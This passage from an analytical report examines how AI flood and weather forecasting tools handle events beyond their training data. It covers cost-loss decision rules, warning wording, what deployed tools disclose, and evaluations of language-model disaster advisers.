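A check on the output cannot catch an exceptional event if the forecast looks ordinary, as the retrained networks' forecasts of Hurricane Lee did. *WIND* (2026) reports that when AI weather models start from a warmer climate than the one they trained on, they drift back towards the old climate during the forecast and can significantly underestimate an extreme event. A detector applied to the fifth day of the forecast could then measure a smaller distance from the training data than on the first day. Measuring the distance at the start avoids this error. A forecast that begins far from the training data and quickly returns to it should also raise suspicion.

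If the starting conditions are also ordinary, the remaining check is to compare the forecast with what is happening. For an ensemble with mean m and standard deviation s, an observation y and a typical measurement error e, a simple test is

z = (y − m) / √(s² + e²)

If a tool forecast 20 mm of rain for the past hour with a standard deviation of 8 mm, and a gauge with a measurement error of 6 mm recorded 70 mm, the combined standard deviation is 10 mm. The forecast missed by 50 mm, so z is 5. The measurement error should include the difference between one gauge and the average of a grid cell, which can be large in a thunderstorm. A large z means the forecast failed, whether because of chance, a gap in the training data or a fault in the inputs.

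The next table applies these checks in hindsight to three cases from earlier sections and to the invented example of a levee collapse.

| Case | Forecast compared with local records | Distance from training data | Disagreement among models | Live observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubai, 2024 | Alarm, although the best forecasts were good | Large for local data, smaller for global data | Large five days ahead | Alarm once heavy rain begins |
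| Zhengzhou, 2021 | No alarm from the national forecast | Depends on the variables | Large between global and regional models | Alarm from nearby gauges the day before |
| Hurricane Lee, forecast by networks that had no strong cyclones in training | No alarm | Alarm once the storm is stronger than those in training | Almost none | Alarm as the storm strengthens |
| Moderate rain after a levee collapse | No alarm | No alarm unless the levee is an input | None | Alarm when water levels depart from the forecast |

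Observations are the only signal that appears in all four cases, but they need the same care with false alarms. Even with a perfect 50-member ensemble, an observation will exceed every member about once in 51 forecasts. In a network of 1,000 gauges, roughly 20 would do so at any time. High readings at several neighbouring gauges, or over several hours in a row, are stronger evidence than one reading. An automatic quality check that discards values merely because they exceed the local record will remove the most important measurements.

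Gauges may also be missing where the event is worst. In July 2021, ECMWF's verification system had few observations from eastern Belgium, even though the country's meteorological institute reported 271 mm of rain in 48 hours at the town of Jalhay. Waiting for observations also leaves less time to act. In Henan there was still enough, but in a steep valley the first reading that contradicts the forecast may come less than an hour before the flood.

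## What should the tool tell the emergency manager?

An emergency manager deciding whether to close a road tunnel needs to know how doubt about a forecast changes the choice between acting and waiting. A warning that conditions lie beyond the model's training data does not provide this information. Doubt about a reassuring forecast is often a reason to act sooner, because a missed flood usually does far more harm than an unnecessary closure.

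### When a small chance justifies action

Suppose that protecting a district costs C, and that a flood in the unprotected district causes a loss of L. If p is the probability of a flood, waiting has an expected cost of pL, while acting costs C whether or not the flood comes. Acting is therefore cheaper when

p > C/L

*GenCast* (2023), which introduced Google's AI ensemble of that name, traces this cost-loss rule to a 1952 paper by Thompson. With a cost of 1 and a loss of 50, the threshold is 1/50, or 2%.

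If a tool gives a 1% chance of a flood, waiting looks right, since its expected cost is only 0.5. But suppose there is also a 20% chance that the tool is wrong, in which case the true figure is 10%. The overall probability is then

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

Waiting now has an expected loss of 1.4, so the manager should act. With these numbers, acting is better than waiting whenever the chance that the tool is wrong exceeds one in nine.

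Doubt about a forecast can also favour waiting. If a tool puts the probability of an event at 2.5%, but there is a 30% chance that the true figure is 0.5%, the overall probability is 1.9%, just below the threshold. If the tool warns that its forecast is unreliable without giving the likely direction of the error, the manager can't tell whether the doubt favours acting or waiting.

The probability threshold for acting tends to be low for extreme events. *Seamless prediction of high-impact weather events* assumes that extremes generally cause losses much larger than the cost of prevention, so rarer events have smaller cost-loss ratios. Ensembles estimate such small probabilities poorly. When the estimate is the share of members that predict the event, as in the six-hour rain forecasts in *MW-Nowcast* (2026), a 20-member ensemble cannot give a value between 0 and 5%. If the true probability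 of a flood is 2%, even a perfect 51-member ensemble will show no flood 36% of the time. A manager with a 2% threshold therefore cannot treat a displayed 0% as proof that waiting is safe.

### Where the rule breaks down

The rule needs a probability that the tool is wrong, but an event outside the data has no track record from which to estimate one, so the 20% in the example is a judgement. Figures for costs and losses are often missing too. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) found no weather-related decisions with explicit written cost functions, so it uses made-up but plausible ones for tasks such as protecting plants from frost. For an evacuation, someone would also have to put deaths and lost public trust on the same scale as money.

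The simple rule also offers only two choices and assumes that acting prevents the whole loss. Suppose a manager can instead close the tunnels and clear the lowest streets, which costs 0.3 and prevents 70% of the loss. The expected cost of these partial measures is 0.3 + 15p.

| Action | Expected cost if the tool is right (1%) | Expected cost if it is wrong (10%) | Expected cost with a 20% chance that it is wrong (2.8%) |
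|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.50 | 5.00 | 1.40 |
| Partial measures | 0.45 | 1.80 | 0.72 |
| Full evacuation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

*Modelplasticity and Abductive Decision Making* (2022) proposes robust methods for people who doubt their model. One is to average over the plausible models and choose the action with the lowest expected loss, which here is partial measures. Another is minimax, which means choosing the action with the smallest loss under its least favourable model. Here that is full evacuation, because its loss never exceeds 1. The paper also proposes measuring how often the best action changes as the model varies.

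In the example, partial measures are best if the chance that the tool is wrong is below about 41%. A manager can use this threshold more easily than the original 20%, because it only requires judging whether the chance is above or below two in five.

Averaging still depends on the weights, and minimax depends on the worst case someone chooses to include. If that case is always a 10% chance of a flood, minimax leads to a full evacuation at every alarm, even though most alarms for rare events are false. Minimax is easier to justify for a minor precaution than for evacuating a city.

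### What the warning should contain

The decision determines what an out-of-record warning needs to include. The table gives sample wording for an invented city on a river.

| Content | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| What the event has exceeded, and by how much | Three gauges have recorded more than 230 mm since midnight. The highest daily total in this tool's 70 years of data is 190 mm. |
| Which outputs are unreliable, and the likely direction of error | The forecast river peak of 6.1 m is probably too low. |
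| What still holds | Radar supports the forecast that rain will last until at least 22:00. |
| Which actions are sound across the plausible range | Close the riverside tunnel and clear Mill Street now. Both are worthwhile even if the river peaks at 6.1 m. |
| What observation would change the advice | If the bridge gauge passes 5 m before 15:00, evacuate the whole east bank. |

Developers can sometimes tell in advance whether a forecast will be too high or too low. A neural network that forecasts river flow will predict too little when it is close to its built-in ceiling. A weather model trained without strong tropical cyclones will probably underestimate such a storm's strength, so a warning could omit the strength forecast and keep the track. If nobody has tested the direction of the error, the warning should state that the forecast could be too high or too low.

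The tool should translate how far an event exceeds the record into effects on specific places. Hurricane Harvey dropped more than 60 inches (1,500 mm) of rain on parts of southeast Texas in August 2017. The US National Weather Service's *Service Assessment* (2018), a review of its own work, found that residents generally did not understand what that much rain would do. In one riverside mobile-home park, residents knew how high earlier floods had risen and thought the blocks under their homes were tall enough. They did not realise how much farther a few extra feet of water would spread. Local emergency managers wanted flood maps to show individual streets and road closures.

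The assessment recommends communicating the range of possible timing, location, severity and impacts as well as the most likely outcome. A warning about an event beyond the tool's training record can do this by giving two or three scenarios and the streets each would flood.

If the tool links its advice to an observation, a manager can prepare a large action without starting it too early. In Fort Bend County, west of Houston, an evacuation order for more than 200,000 residents depended on the forecast peak of the Brazos River. When the forecast is in doubt, the trigger should be a measured water level, set low enough to leave time to evacuate. If an evacuation takes six hours and the river can rise half a metre an hour, the trigger must be at least 3 m below the dangerous level.

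*Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making* (Weyrich, Scolobig and colleagues, 2020) summarises earlier research, which holds that a warning should give the hazard, location, time, guidance and source, and that its style should be specific, consistent, accurate, certain and clear. For an event outside the training data, a message can still be certain about the rain already measured and the tunnel that must close, even if it can't be certain about the river's peak.

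Plain wording matters because a manager may have to forward the message within minutes. *Alert! Crafting evidence-based warning messages with Generative AI*, by Snair, Miller and Erwin, includes a simulated chemical spill alert that tells everyone in the "ERZ" to "initiate SIP protocols" (shelter in place). A message from the tool that read "Out-of-distribution input detected" would be just as obscure. PreventionWeb contrasts a bare order to evacuate from a fire with a message that names the threatened neighbourhood, the highway to take and the road that fire has already blocked.

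### The Harvey message

At 12:44 p.m. Eastern time on 27 August 2017, as Harvey flooded Houston, the National Weather Service posted a message that came close to an out-of-record warning from human forecasters: "This event is unprecedented & all impacts are unknown & beyond anything experienced" (quoted in Leaf, *Harvey*, 2017). The message then told people to follow officials' orders. Forecasters near Houston had already decided their usual language was inadequate. "We were pulling from the dictionary," said Dan Reilly, who coordinated warnings at the local office, according to Claims Journal's *National Weather Service Staff Said Harvey Was Unprecedented* (2017).

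The message conveyed that past experience was no longer a guide, but it did not state how far conditions would exceed that experience. The phrase "all impacts are unknown" also denied too much knowledge. Forecasters had correctly predicted that the storm would slow down over southeast Texas and cause extreme rain, and they knew that rivers and streets would flood. A second message that day, which AlterNet (2017) reproduces, was more useful. It told people in life-threatening floods to move to a higher floor with windows or to the roof, which was sound advice for a wide range of water depths.

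People may not know what to do when a warning does not cover their situation. The Houston office told people not to travel unless they were fleeing an area subject to flooding. A resident whose relatives had waist-high water in a one-storey house replied on Facebook, "Do they just sit there and wait it out?"

Reviewers for the National Weather Service later interviewed 28 members of the public. About half had heard that the flooding would break records or be worse than anything they had experienced. Only a minority evacuated, but almost all had bought food, water and batteries so they could stay at home. Staying was not necessarily a mistake, since officials in Houston had asked residents not to leave. The interviews cannot isolate the effect of one message, because the sample was small and six local offices issued 372 short-notice warnings for tornadoes, flash floods and thunderstorms in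 six days.

### Does stronger wording change what people do?

Controlled studies find that the wording of a warning has small effects at best. *Is storm surge scary?* (Morss, Cuite and colleagues, 2018) showed 1,716 coastal residents messages about an imaginary hurricane. On a seven-point scale, their intention to evacuate averaged 5.16 after a message about severe impacts and 4.84 after a milder one. It averaged 5.15 after a frightening message about personal danger and 4.87 after a neutral one. Each change in wording explained less than 1% of the variation in people's intentions. Having evacuated before Hurricane Sandy in 2012 was a much stronger predictor.

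The frightening message also seemed slightly more overblown than the neutral one, but the message about impacts did not. Neither message changed how much people expected to trust the source in future.

People may respond differently when the danger is real. Weyrich and colleagues tested warnings in a Swiss weather app during actual windstorms in the winter of 2018–2019. They randomly gave users either a standard warning or one that also described likely impacts, such as falling branches and disrupted traffic, and analysed 2,615 responses. Describing the impacts made no measurable difference to behaviour. People were more likely to act when the wind was close or severe.

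This is better evidence about behaviour than responses to an imaginary hurricane, although it relies on users' own reports and none of the storms reached the highest warning level. Both versions included advice on what to do, so the experiment is not evidence that warnings can omit it. *The influence of impact-based severe weather warnings on risk perceptions* reaches a similar conclusion from another survey, in which descriptions of impacts raised people's concern and understanding but did not lead them to take more action.

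More extreme language may also stop working beyond some point. In *The Influence of Consequence-Based Messages on Public Responses to Tornado Warnings*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned residents of tornado-prone regions to see warnings with different projected consequences. Weyrich and colleagues report that above a threshold, projecting worse consequences no longer significantly raised the likelihood of protective action. A tool that calls every unfamiliar event catastrophic would therefore gain little and would be wrong about the events that turn out to be harmless.

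None of these experiments tested emergency managers, and none tested a statement that a forecasting tool is operating outside its training data. The results are still a reason to use the limited space in a warning for actions and places before adding stronger adjectives.

### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

During Harvey, 90% of tornado warnings in the worst-affected region were false alarms, compared with a national average of 72%. Some emergency managers told the National Weather Service's reviewers that they had begun to ignore the warnings or had switched off notifications. Others thought the constant alerts woke people up and kept them watchful. The reviewers found no false-alarm problem among residents in the areas with the most tornado warnings. *The Visual Language of Tornado Warnings*, a master's thesis, also found no support for fears of over-warning. People who reported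 more fatigue with warnings trusted forecasters more.

Carnation, Washington, fared worse. After repeated false alarms, its mayor drove to the evacuation site each time the siren sounded and found that "nobody's coming up," according to Nautilus. This may be because Houston residents could see an emergency around them even when no tornado arrived, while Carnation residents saw no flood. If so, people should be more likely to keep trusting out-of-record warnings after a false alarm if the warnings cite visible facts, such as the readings of nearby gauges, rather than only an anomaly score.

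Wernstedt, Roberts and colleagues surveyed 231 US county emergency managers in *How emergency managers (mis?)interpret forecasts*. Some imagined that they had taken costly action against a flood that never came. Of these, 56% said this would not change their willingness to act next time, 27% said it would make them more willing, and 18% said it would make them less willing. A separate group judged how another manager would react, and 48% expected that manager to be less willing. People may have given flattering answers about themselves, so the 48% figure could be closer to real behaviour.

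Managers worried much more about missing a flood than about raising a false alarm. After an imagined false alarm, 18% were concerned about their job security, compared with 64% after a flood on which they had failed to act. Managers with these incentives may welcome a reason to act on weak evidence, so the warning should include an honest estimate of the false-alarm rate.

### How emergency managers use stated uncertainty

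Most emergency managers who answer surveys say they use probabilities. The WxEM Project's *Wave 6* received more than 230 responses from emergency managers, and only seven had to answer the follow-up question for people who do not use them. But the manager eventually has to act or wait. Early interviews in *An Examination of Decision-Making by Emergency Managers During Severe Weather Events* suggest that managers reduce a lot of information to a yes-or-no decision.

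The format of a number can affect that decision. In a survey by Wernstedt and colleagues, some managers read that a flood could severely damage "1 out of every 10 homes", and others read of "a 0.1 probability that homes could be severely damaged". In the first group, 68% rated their likelihood of activating a costly emergency plan above the middle of the scale, compared with 39% in the second. The researchers treat the two descriptions as equivalent, but the first can be read as near-certain damage to 100 of the scenario's 1,000 homes, and the second as a small chance of damage to all of them. Part of the gap may come from this ambiguity, so a tool should specify whether its 10% refers to the chance of a flood or the share of homes at risk.

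Managers' choices changed even more when the same outcomes were described as losses instead of gains. When a plan was described as certain to "save" 25 of 100 homes, 65% of managers preferred it to a gamble with a 25% chance of saving all 100. When the same plan was described as certain to "result in the destruction" of 75 homes, only 9% preferred it. A tool that recommends an action should therefore show both how many homes are likely to survive and how many are likely to be lost.

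Familiar labels can also weaken a message. Gulacsik, Joslyn and colleagues (2022), in *Do Advisories, Warnings, or Color Coding Matter to Risk Perception and Precautionary Decisions?*, gave 17 public safety officials a series of briefings on wind and snow. Among the ten who saw a colour-coded version, the average rating of the event's likelihood fell from 72 to 65 out of 100, mostly because they took minor events less seriously. The other seven saw briefings labelled "advisory" or "warning" and recommended fewer actions than they did after plain text, probably because "advisory" sounded mild. These groups are tiny, but the results are a reason not to fit an out-of-record warning into an existing colour or category, especially after Zhengzhou, where the city stayed open despite five red alerts.

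The tool also has to give numbers that managers can combine with their local knowledge. For *Increasing the Value of Uncertain Weather and River Forecasts for Emergency Managers*, Hoss and Fischbeck (2016) interviewed 17 emergency managers in river towns. These managers translate forecasts to local topography and use their contacts and reputation to get people to act. Such a manager can do more with "the river may rise 1 to 2 m above the forecast" than with a low confidence score.

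### Continue, switch, withhold or hand over?

After a detector raises an alarm, the tool can keep issuing its forecast with a wider range. This still gives the manager information, and it is enough when one action is best throughout the range. However, nobody knows how much wider the range should be, because the errors used to set it came from familiar cases. If a tool had put a range of 110 to 190 mm around the national forecast for Zhengzhou and then doubled its width, the new range would have been 70 to 230 mm, far below the 624 mm that the city's station recorded. When the likely direction of error is known, "at least 150 mm, and possibly several times more" conveys the uncertainty better than a symmetrical range.

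Switching to a physics-based model makes sense if that model is more reliable for the variable being forecast, but an automatic switch would have discarded the AI model's better forecasts of record heat in 2022. Developers should choose the fallback for each variable in advance, using tests on severe events.

A second forecast can also confuse people. During Harvey, Texas officials received output from the experimental National Water Model alongside the official river forecasts. The model's output changed considerably from run to run, and a hydrologist at the state operations centre spent significant time explaining why the two disagreed. Some officials began to doubt the official forecasts. But state emergency managers valued the model's flood maps for areas away from the main rivers, where they had no other forecast map. A fallback is most useful where the main tool has no reliable forecast,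 and the screen should show clearly which forecast to act on now.

Simple rules, such as closing schools at a red alert, do not require an accurate forecast of the peak. But these rules are also based on past events. The National Weather Service's software for rating flood threats used only 72 hours of rain. Harvey's rain lasted longer, so the software rated the threat too low, and forecasters had to raise it to "extreme" by hand in several places.

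Withholding a recommendation prevents a manager from following a bad one, but silence in a crisis is also harmful. Without a recommendation, managers usually wait, which in the earlier example has an expected cost of 1.40, compared with 0.72 for partial measures. People may also take a missing alert as a sign that there is no danger. A tool can withhold its estimate of the flood's peak while still showing gauge readings and recommending cheap precautions. If faulty inputs make all of its output unusable, it should display a notice that it has stopped and list whom to call.

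Handing over to an expert can add knowledge that no model contains. When Harvey re-formed in the Gulf of Mexico, no model explicitly forecast that it would become a hurricane before landfall. Sixty hours before landfall, National Hurricane Center forecasters nevertheless wrote that they expected a hurricane, though they did not yet foresee that it would arrive as a Category 4 storm.

The cost-loss rule also applies to handing a case over to an expert. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) recommends review when the probability of a fault exceeds the cost of review divided by the loss it would prevent. With a 30% chance of a fault, review is worthwhile if it costs 20% of that loss, but not if it costs 40%. In a flash flood, the cost includes the delay while the expert studies the case.

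The expert may also know no more than the tool, since people's experience is limited to past events too, and it misled officials in Zhengzhou. Experts may also be exhausted or unavailable. Foubert, Park and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 professionals for *Investigating the Role of AI in Emergency Management* and describe pervasive staffing problems. During Harvey, some river forecasters worked shifts longer than 12 hours, and the hurricane centre's storm surge unit had only one federal employee. One large storm could also put tools in dozens of towns outside their data at once, and all the calls would go to the same few experts.

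By default, the tool should withdraw the unreliable figure, keep the outputs that are still reliable, show the fallback chosen in advance and recommend precautions that are sound across the plausible range. It should alert an expert at the same time, but the precautions should not wait for the expert's reply.

### Relying too much on the tool

A warning has no effect if the manager has stopped questioning the tool. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines overreliance as relying on a language model beyond its warranted capabilities, for example by accepting a wrong answer. The opposite failure is to ignore good advice, often after seeing the system make mistakes. Warning too rarely that an event is outside the training record encourages overreliance, while warning too often encourages managers to ignore good advice.

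Ibrahim and colleagues review research in which displaying a system's uncertainty changed how much people relied on it. Emergency managers have little time, and time pressure makes people more likely to accept an answer without checking it. Language models can also state fabricated content as fluently and confidently as facts. If a language model summarises the forecast, it might shorten or soften the warning that the event is outside the training record. Developers can avoid this by sending a fixed warning text directly to the manager's screen.

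There is little direct evidence on how emergency managers rely on AI. In the workshops behind *To What Extent Should Emergency Managers Trust Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), most practitioners were cautious, partly because they could not see how the systems reached their results. This caution may not last, since Snair and colleagues report that emergency managers' willingness to adopt AI grows significantly with hands-on experience. Seeing a tool succeed in a hundred ordinary storms gives a manager good reason to trust it in the next ordinary one, but little evidence of how it will perform in a storm outside its training data.

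Ibrahim and colleagues list friction, or small obstacles added to an interface, among the features that influence reliance. A tool could hide the unreliable forecast of the river's peak until the manager opens the warning, then show it beside the fallback forecast and the latest gauge reading. This takes a few seconds and should not delay the recommended precautions, which belong at the top of the screen.

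## Do the tools now in use say when an event is outside their data?

Press reports on the AI flood tools in Dublin and Ningbo, and Google's page on its urban flash-flood model, do not mention any warning for events outside the tools' data. The tools may have such a warning, but an agency relying on these descriptions could not tell when to stop trusting a forecast. A language model that passes on the forecast would not be able to tell either, and the best-known tests of such models on disasters do not measure this ability.

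### What the flood tools disclose

Dublin City Council and the infrastructure company EMR presented a pilot flood warning system in November 2026. According to South East Radio's *AI Flood Prediction Project Could Be Rolled Out Nationwide*, it combines ten years of data with river levels, rainfall and forecasts from Met Éireann, the Irish weather service, and sends warnings to council staff and homeowners. *New AI early warning system for major floods to pilot in Dublin* (Costa, 2026) says the warnings come 13 to 21 hours ahead. South East Radio does not report the highest river level in the data, the system's error rate, or what the system displays when a river passes that level. It is also unclear whether the ten years include Storm Chandra, which flooded parts of Dublin in January 2026.

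The system's data cover only ten years. In a stable climate with independent years, the largest flood in any 20 years is equally likely to fall in the first ten or the last ten. At any one gauge, there is therefore an even chance that the river will exceed every level in the data during the system's first decade of use. The chance that the data include even one 50-year flood is only 18%. Even with a good rainfall forecast from Met Éireann, the system would still have to turn the rain into a river level that may be outside its data.

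In Ningbo, on China's east coast, software recommends how much water to release from reservoirs before and during a storm. Releasing too much may leave the city short of water later, while releasing too little may leave no room for the flood. Global Times' *Chinese cities turn to AI forecasts, smart radar networks* (2026) reports that an AI model cut the time for a full flood calculation from 5–10 minutes to 5–10 seconds. The model updates its recommendations every five minutes, and a linked platform lets operators manage 16 reservoirs together.

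The article does not describe the model's training data or limits. If the developers trained it to reproduce the slower calculation, as the Chicago researchers did with their flood simulator, its training data would be simulated floods. Operators could then check it in an exceptional storm by running the slower calculation alongside it, which would take at most ten minutes, or two update intervals.

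Google's *How does the Urban Flash Flood Model Work?* describes a model that uses seven days of past weather and a 24-hour forecast to estimate the probability of a flash flood in each 20 by 20 km square. Google built a global dataset of past floods to train the model, and tests it on floods from times and places kept out of training. The page does not give the training period or mention rain heavier than any in the data. These tests measure how the model handles new floods, but those floods may all be smaller than the next record flood.

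The page does state that the model cannot predict floods caused by dam or levee failures. This disclosure is useful because no check on the weather would detect a levee collapse. But it is a permanent notice on a help page, and an official whose levee has just failed needs to see it beside the forecast.

| Tool | Data behind it | Stated limits | Warning for events beyond the data |
|---|---|---|---|
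| Dublin's flood alerts | Ten years of local data | None in South East Radio's report | None in South East Radio's report |
| Ningbo's reservoir software | Missing from Global Times' report | None in Global Times' report | None in Global Times' report |
| Google's urban flash-flood model | Global dataset of past floods, with no period given | Only floods caused by weather, and only in densely populated areas | None on Google's page |

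Google forecasts rivers with a separate model and publishes the results on its Flood Hub website. Bellingcat's *Google Flood Hub*, a guide for investigators, explains that users can choose to display extra gauges marked as lower confidence. At some gauges where the model has not shown clear flooding patterns, Google shows only the river forecast, without a flood map. These precautions are sensible, but the confidence label applies to the gauge, so a high-confidence gauge would keep its label even during a record flood.

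Google has also released the software behind its river forecasts. PreventionWeb describes it as a set of LSTM networks that users can train on Caravan, an open collection of river data. An agency that trains its own version could calculate the highest flow the network can predict, if there is one, and compare it with the worst flood in local history. ECMWF's AIFL was also trained on Caravan. Its forecasts do not yet include uncertainty estimates, though Taccari and colleagues plan to add probabilities.

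At the US National Hurricane Center, AI guidance goes to professional forecasters, who can discount it before they advise anyone else. To do so, they need to know a model's weaknesses for each variable. For example, a single confidence label for Google's FGN would hide the difference between its good forecasts of cyclone tracks and its weak forecasts of wind.

Some agencies are also investing in better observations, which can expose a bad forecast even when the tool gives no warning. Nanyang, a city in Henan, has installed four new radars and connected its weather data to video cameras at underpasses, tunnels and river embankments. Forecasters can compare instrument readings with conditions on the ground.

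### A dispute over Google's river forecasts

Accuracy figures can also mislead users if they come from common floods or a lenient test. Google's 2024 paper on its river model (Nearing and colleagues) reported reliable predictions of extreme floods. Li, Razavi and colleagues (2026) rescored the results in *When are AI models ready for deployment?* and concluded that the model was much less accurate than Google reported.

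The original test calculated flood thresholds separately for the forecasts and the observations. Suppose a 10-year flood is 100 cubic metres per second in the observations but 80 in the forecasts. If the model predicts 85 and the river reaches 110, the original test counts a correct prediction because each value exceeds its own threshold. Li and colleagues count a miss because 85 is below the observed threshold. They also required the forecast and the flood to cross the threshold on the same day, while the original test allowed a difference of two days.

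Both tests used the F1 score, which combines precision (P), the share of flood predictions that were correct, with recall (R), the share of floods that the model caught:

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

For 5-year floods, requiring a same-day match reduced the median score from about 0.42 to below 0.20, where 1 is a perfect score. Li and colleagues then applied both changes and pooled the rarest floods from all 5,065 river basins, because only about 260 basins had a 100-year flood in the data.

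| Flood | Share of floods caught | Share of predictions that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10-year | Less than 6% | 7% |
| 50-year | Less than 5% | 2% |
| 100-year | Less than 6% | 1% |

These results are for "nowcasts", which estimate the river's current state. A two-day error is serious in a nowcast, since the model could report a flood that has already passed. But the same-day rule is also harsh, because it can count both a false alarm and a miss if the model places a flood just before midnight and it arrives just after. The separate thresholds correct for a model that is always too low, as ECMWF does when it compares forecasts with the model's own climate. They are reasonable for testing an alert that means "unusually high for this river", but not for testing a predicted water level.

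The new scores are also weak evidence that the model does especially badly on rare floods. It caught about the same small share of 100-year floods as of 10-year floods. Its predictions of 100-year floods were correct less often, but partly because such floods are so uncommon. GloFAS, the established global system that Google used for comparison, also scored much worse under the stricter rules. An emergency manager can still conclude that a "100-year flood" alert needs confirmation from local gauges, and that the absence of an alert is little reassurance.

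### How a language-model adviser differs

A forecasting model has a fixed list of inputs, and its developers can state the period and the largest values in its training data. A language model learns from a vast body of text and can answer almost any question about a flood, but it has no explicit range outside which its advice becomes unreliable. Its advice also depends on the forecasts and documents it receives, so the advice can be wrong because the forecast is wrong, the emergency plan does not fit the event, or the model misreads either one.

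*Risk to Resilience* (Rahim, 2026) describes demonstrations in coastal Louisiana in which a language model runs a flood simulator, looks up exposed buildings and consults the state's hazard mitigation plan. The unsolved problems it lists include sensitivity to the wording of the question and uncertainty about where data came from. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Disaster Management* (Lei, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reviews systems that rewrite automatic alerts as public warnings, and one that looks up past floods to set a risk level and recommend actions.

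Rewriting a forecast can remove a caveat, such as "probably too low" after a river peak. Looking up past floods can cause a different error, because a typical search returns the closest few cases, however poor the match. When 624 mm of rain fell on Zhengzhou in a day, a search of the city's rainfall record would have returned the day in July 1978 with 189.4 mm. A language model could then recommend a response suited to less than a third of the rain that fell. Developers can reduce this risk by setting a minimum similarity and showing how far the new event exceeds the closest match.

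A language model could also help people recognise an unfamiliar event. Its training text may describe storms that are missing from a local tool's data, such as the one that hit Zhumadian in 1975. If the tool supplies the period and maximum values of its training record, the language model can compare them with the latest gauge readings. But it cannot report limits that the tool's developers never disclosed.

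Making the advice more consistent does not solve the problem. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy-Constrained Strategy Optimization in Urban Floods*, built a prototype that plans traffic and other city services during floods, using emergency reports and logs of past responses. Language models can give different plans for the same situation, so the researchers limit the entropy of the main plan:

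H = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

Here p(a) is the probability the model assigns to action a. Entropy is zero when one action has all the probability and high when many actions have similar probabilities. Limiting entropy makes the plan steadier, which is useful in a familiar flood. In an unprecedented flood, wide disagreement among possible plans may be the only sign that past responses no longer apply, and the limit would suppress it.

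As another safeguard, the prototype monitors water depth, travel times, cancelled trips and successful arrivals, and makes a new plan when the results fall too far short of its best earlier performance. This could catch a bad plan in any kind of flood, but only after the plan has begun to fail. Ji and colleagues tested the system in a simulated city, so a failed plan could not hurt anyone.

Government planning has focused on supplying these models with data. *Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research* (Barr, Lesperance and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US Department of Homeland Security, covers data storage, links between AI agents, missing data, and the auditing of AI systems. It treats two of the eight layers in its framework, reasoning and applications, as beyond its scope. In those layers, a language model would be used to assess whether a plan fits the event.

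### What DisastQA measures

*DisastQA* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions and 1,000 questions requiring a written answer, covering eight kinds of disaster, from floods to conflict. A language model drafted questions from existing documents, and five researchers with experience in disaster work checked and revised them.

Each model answered under three conditions: from its training alone, with the correct passage mixed with four distracting ones, and with only the correct passage. Human reviewers also broke 200 of the reference answers into separate facts and counted how many each model's answer included. The table shows a selection of models.

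| Model | Multiple choice, no documents | Multiple choice, mixed passages | Multiple choice, correct passage only | Facts included in written answers, mixed passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93.1% | 96.7% | 99.7% | 93.5% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 92.2% | 95.4% | 96.7% | 91.5% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 88.7% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 87.1% |
| Qwen-3-0.6B | 74.6% | 82.9% | 88.1% | 85.7% |

The distracting passages reduced GPT-5.2's multiple-choice score by only three points, but its error rate rose about ninefold, from 0.35% to 3.3%. Written answers from Gemma-7B, a smaller model, included 69.7% of the facts when it was given the mixed passages and 72.9% when it was given no documents. An adviser that receives a pile of reports during a flood could therefore do worse than one that receives none, although few of the models did worse with documents than without, and the strongest have improved since.

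These results are good evidence that language models can find and use established facts about disasters, but they don't show that the models can detect when those facts do not apply. Every multiple-choice question has exactly one correct option, and the mixed passages always include the one with the answer, so the tests never present a situation that none of the model's documents covers. The score for written answers counts only the required facts that are present, so an answer with all of them and one false instruction would still score 100%.

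### Early plans and emergency triage

Tests of the first language-model planners were even less demanding. *DisasterResponseGPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2023) gave three models guidelines from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency and one fictional scenario, in which an earthquake causes a landslide that blocks the only main road into a Californian town. The models produced plans within seconds, and the researchers judged these plans comparable to a single plan written by a person.

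The plans differed in ways that could matter. GPT-4's plan stabilised the hill before clearing the road, while the human plan cleared the road first. Only GPT-3.5's plan, like the human one, sent rescuers to survivors beyond the blockage. The system always asked for three plans and an explanation of why each was feasible, which leaves little room for a model to answer that none of its plans fits. All three models are long out of date, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest.

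A better study of how language models make urgent decisions comes from medicine. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a test in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, decided whether patients in written cases needed emergency care. ChatGPT Health caught about 48% of the emergencies and wrongly flagged about 10% of the other cases as emergencies. Other models caught 94–100% of the emergencies and wrongly flagged 12–28% of the other cases.

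The researchers asked each model for the probability of an emergency and, separately, for a recommendation. The models were good at ranking patients by risk, including the small model that reportedly powered ChatGPT Health. Much of the difference came from how high the probability had to be before a model recommended emergency care. If an unnecessary referral costs F and a missed emergency costs M, the best threshold is

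F/(F + M)

If missing an emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary hospital visit, a patient should go to hospital when the probability of an emergency is above 1 in 11. This is the same cost-loss rule used for floods.

When the prompt described a missed emergency as five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies the small model caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. Most of the more capable models also followed such instructions, though some adjusted less than they should have. An agency that uses a language model for flood advice should therefore specify how it weighs a missed flood against an unnecessary evacuation. Otherwise the advice will reflect the model's default weighting, which Yamin and colleagues found varied between models and even between settings of the same model.

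The size of the effect in medicine may not carry over. The main analysis had 64 emergency cases, but these probably represent only four medical situations, because the original study used 16 versions of each. None involved a condition unknown to medicine. Most models also gave poorly calibrated probabilities. Yamin and colleagues suggest correcting for this by choosing the threshold from cases that local experts have reviewed. They caution that this works only while the relationship between estimated risk and actual outcomes stays stable, and an event outside the data may change it.

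### Do language models decline when they should?

A test that counts only correct answers rewards guessing. On a question with four options, a random guess earns 0.25 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. If each wrong answer instead loses w points, a model that believes it has probability p of being right should answer only when

p > w/(1 + w)

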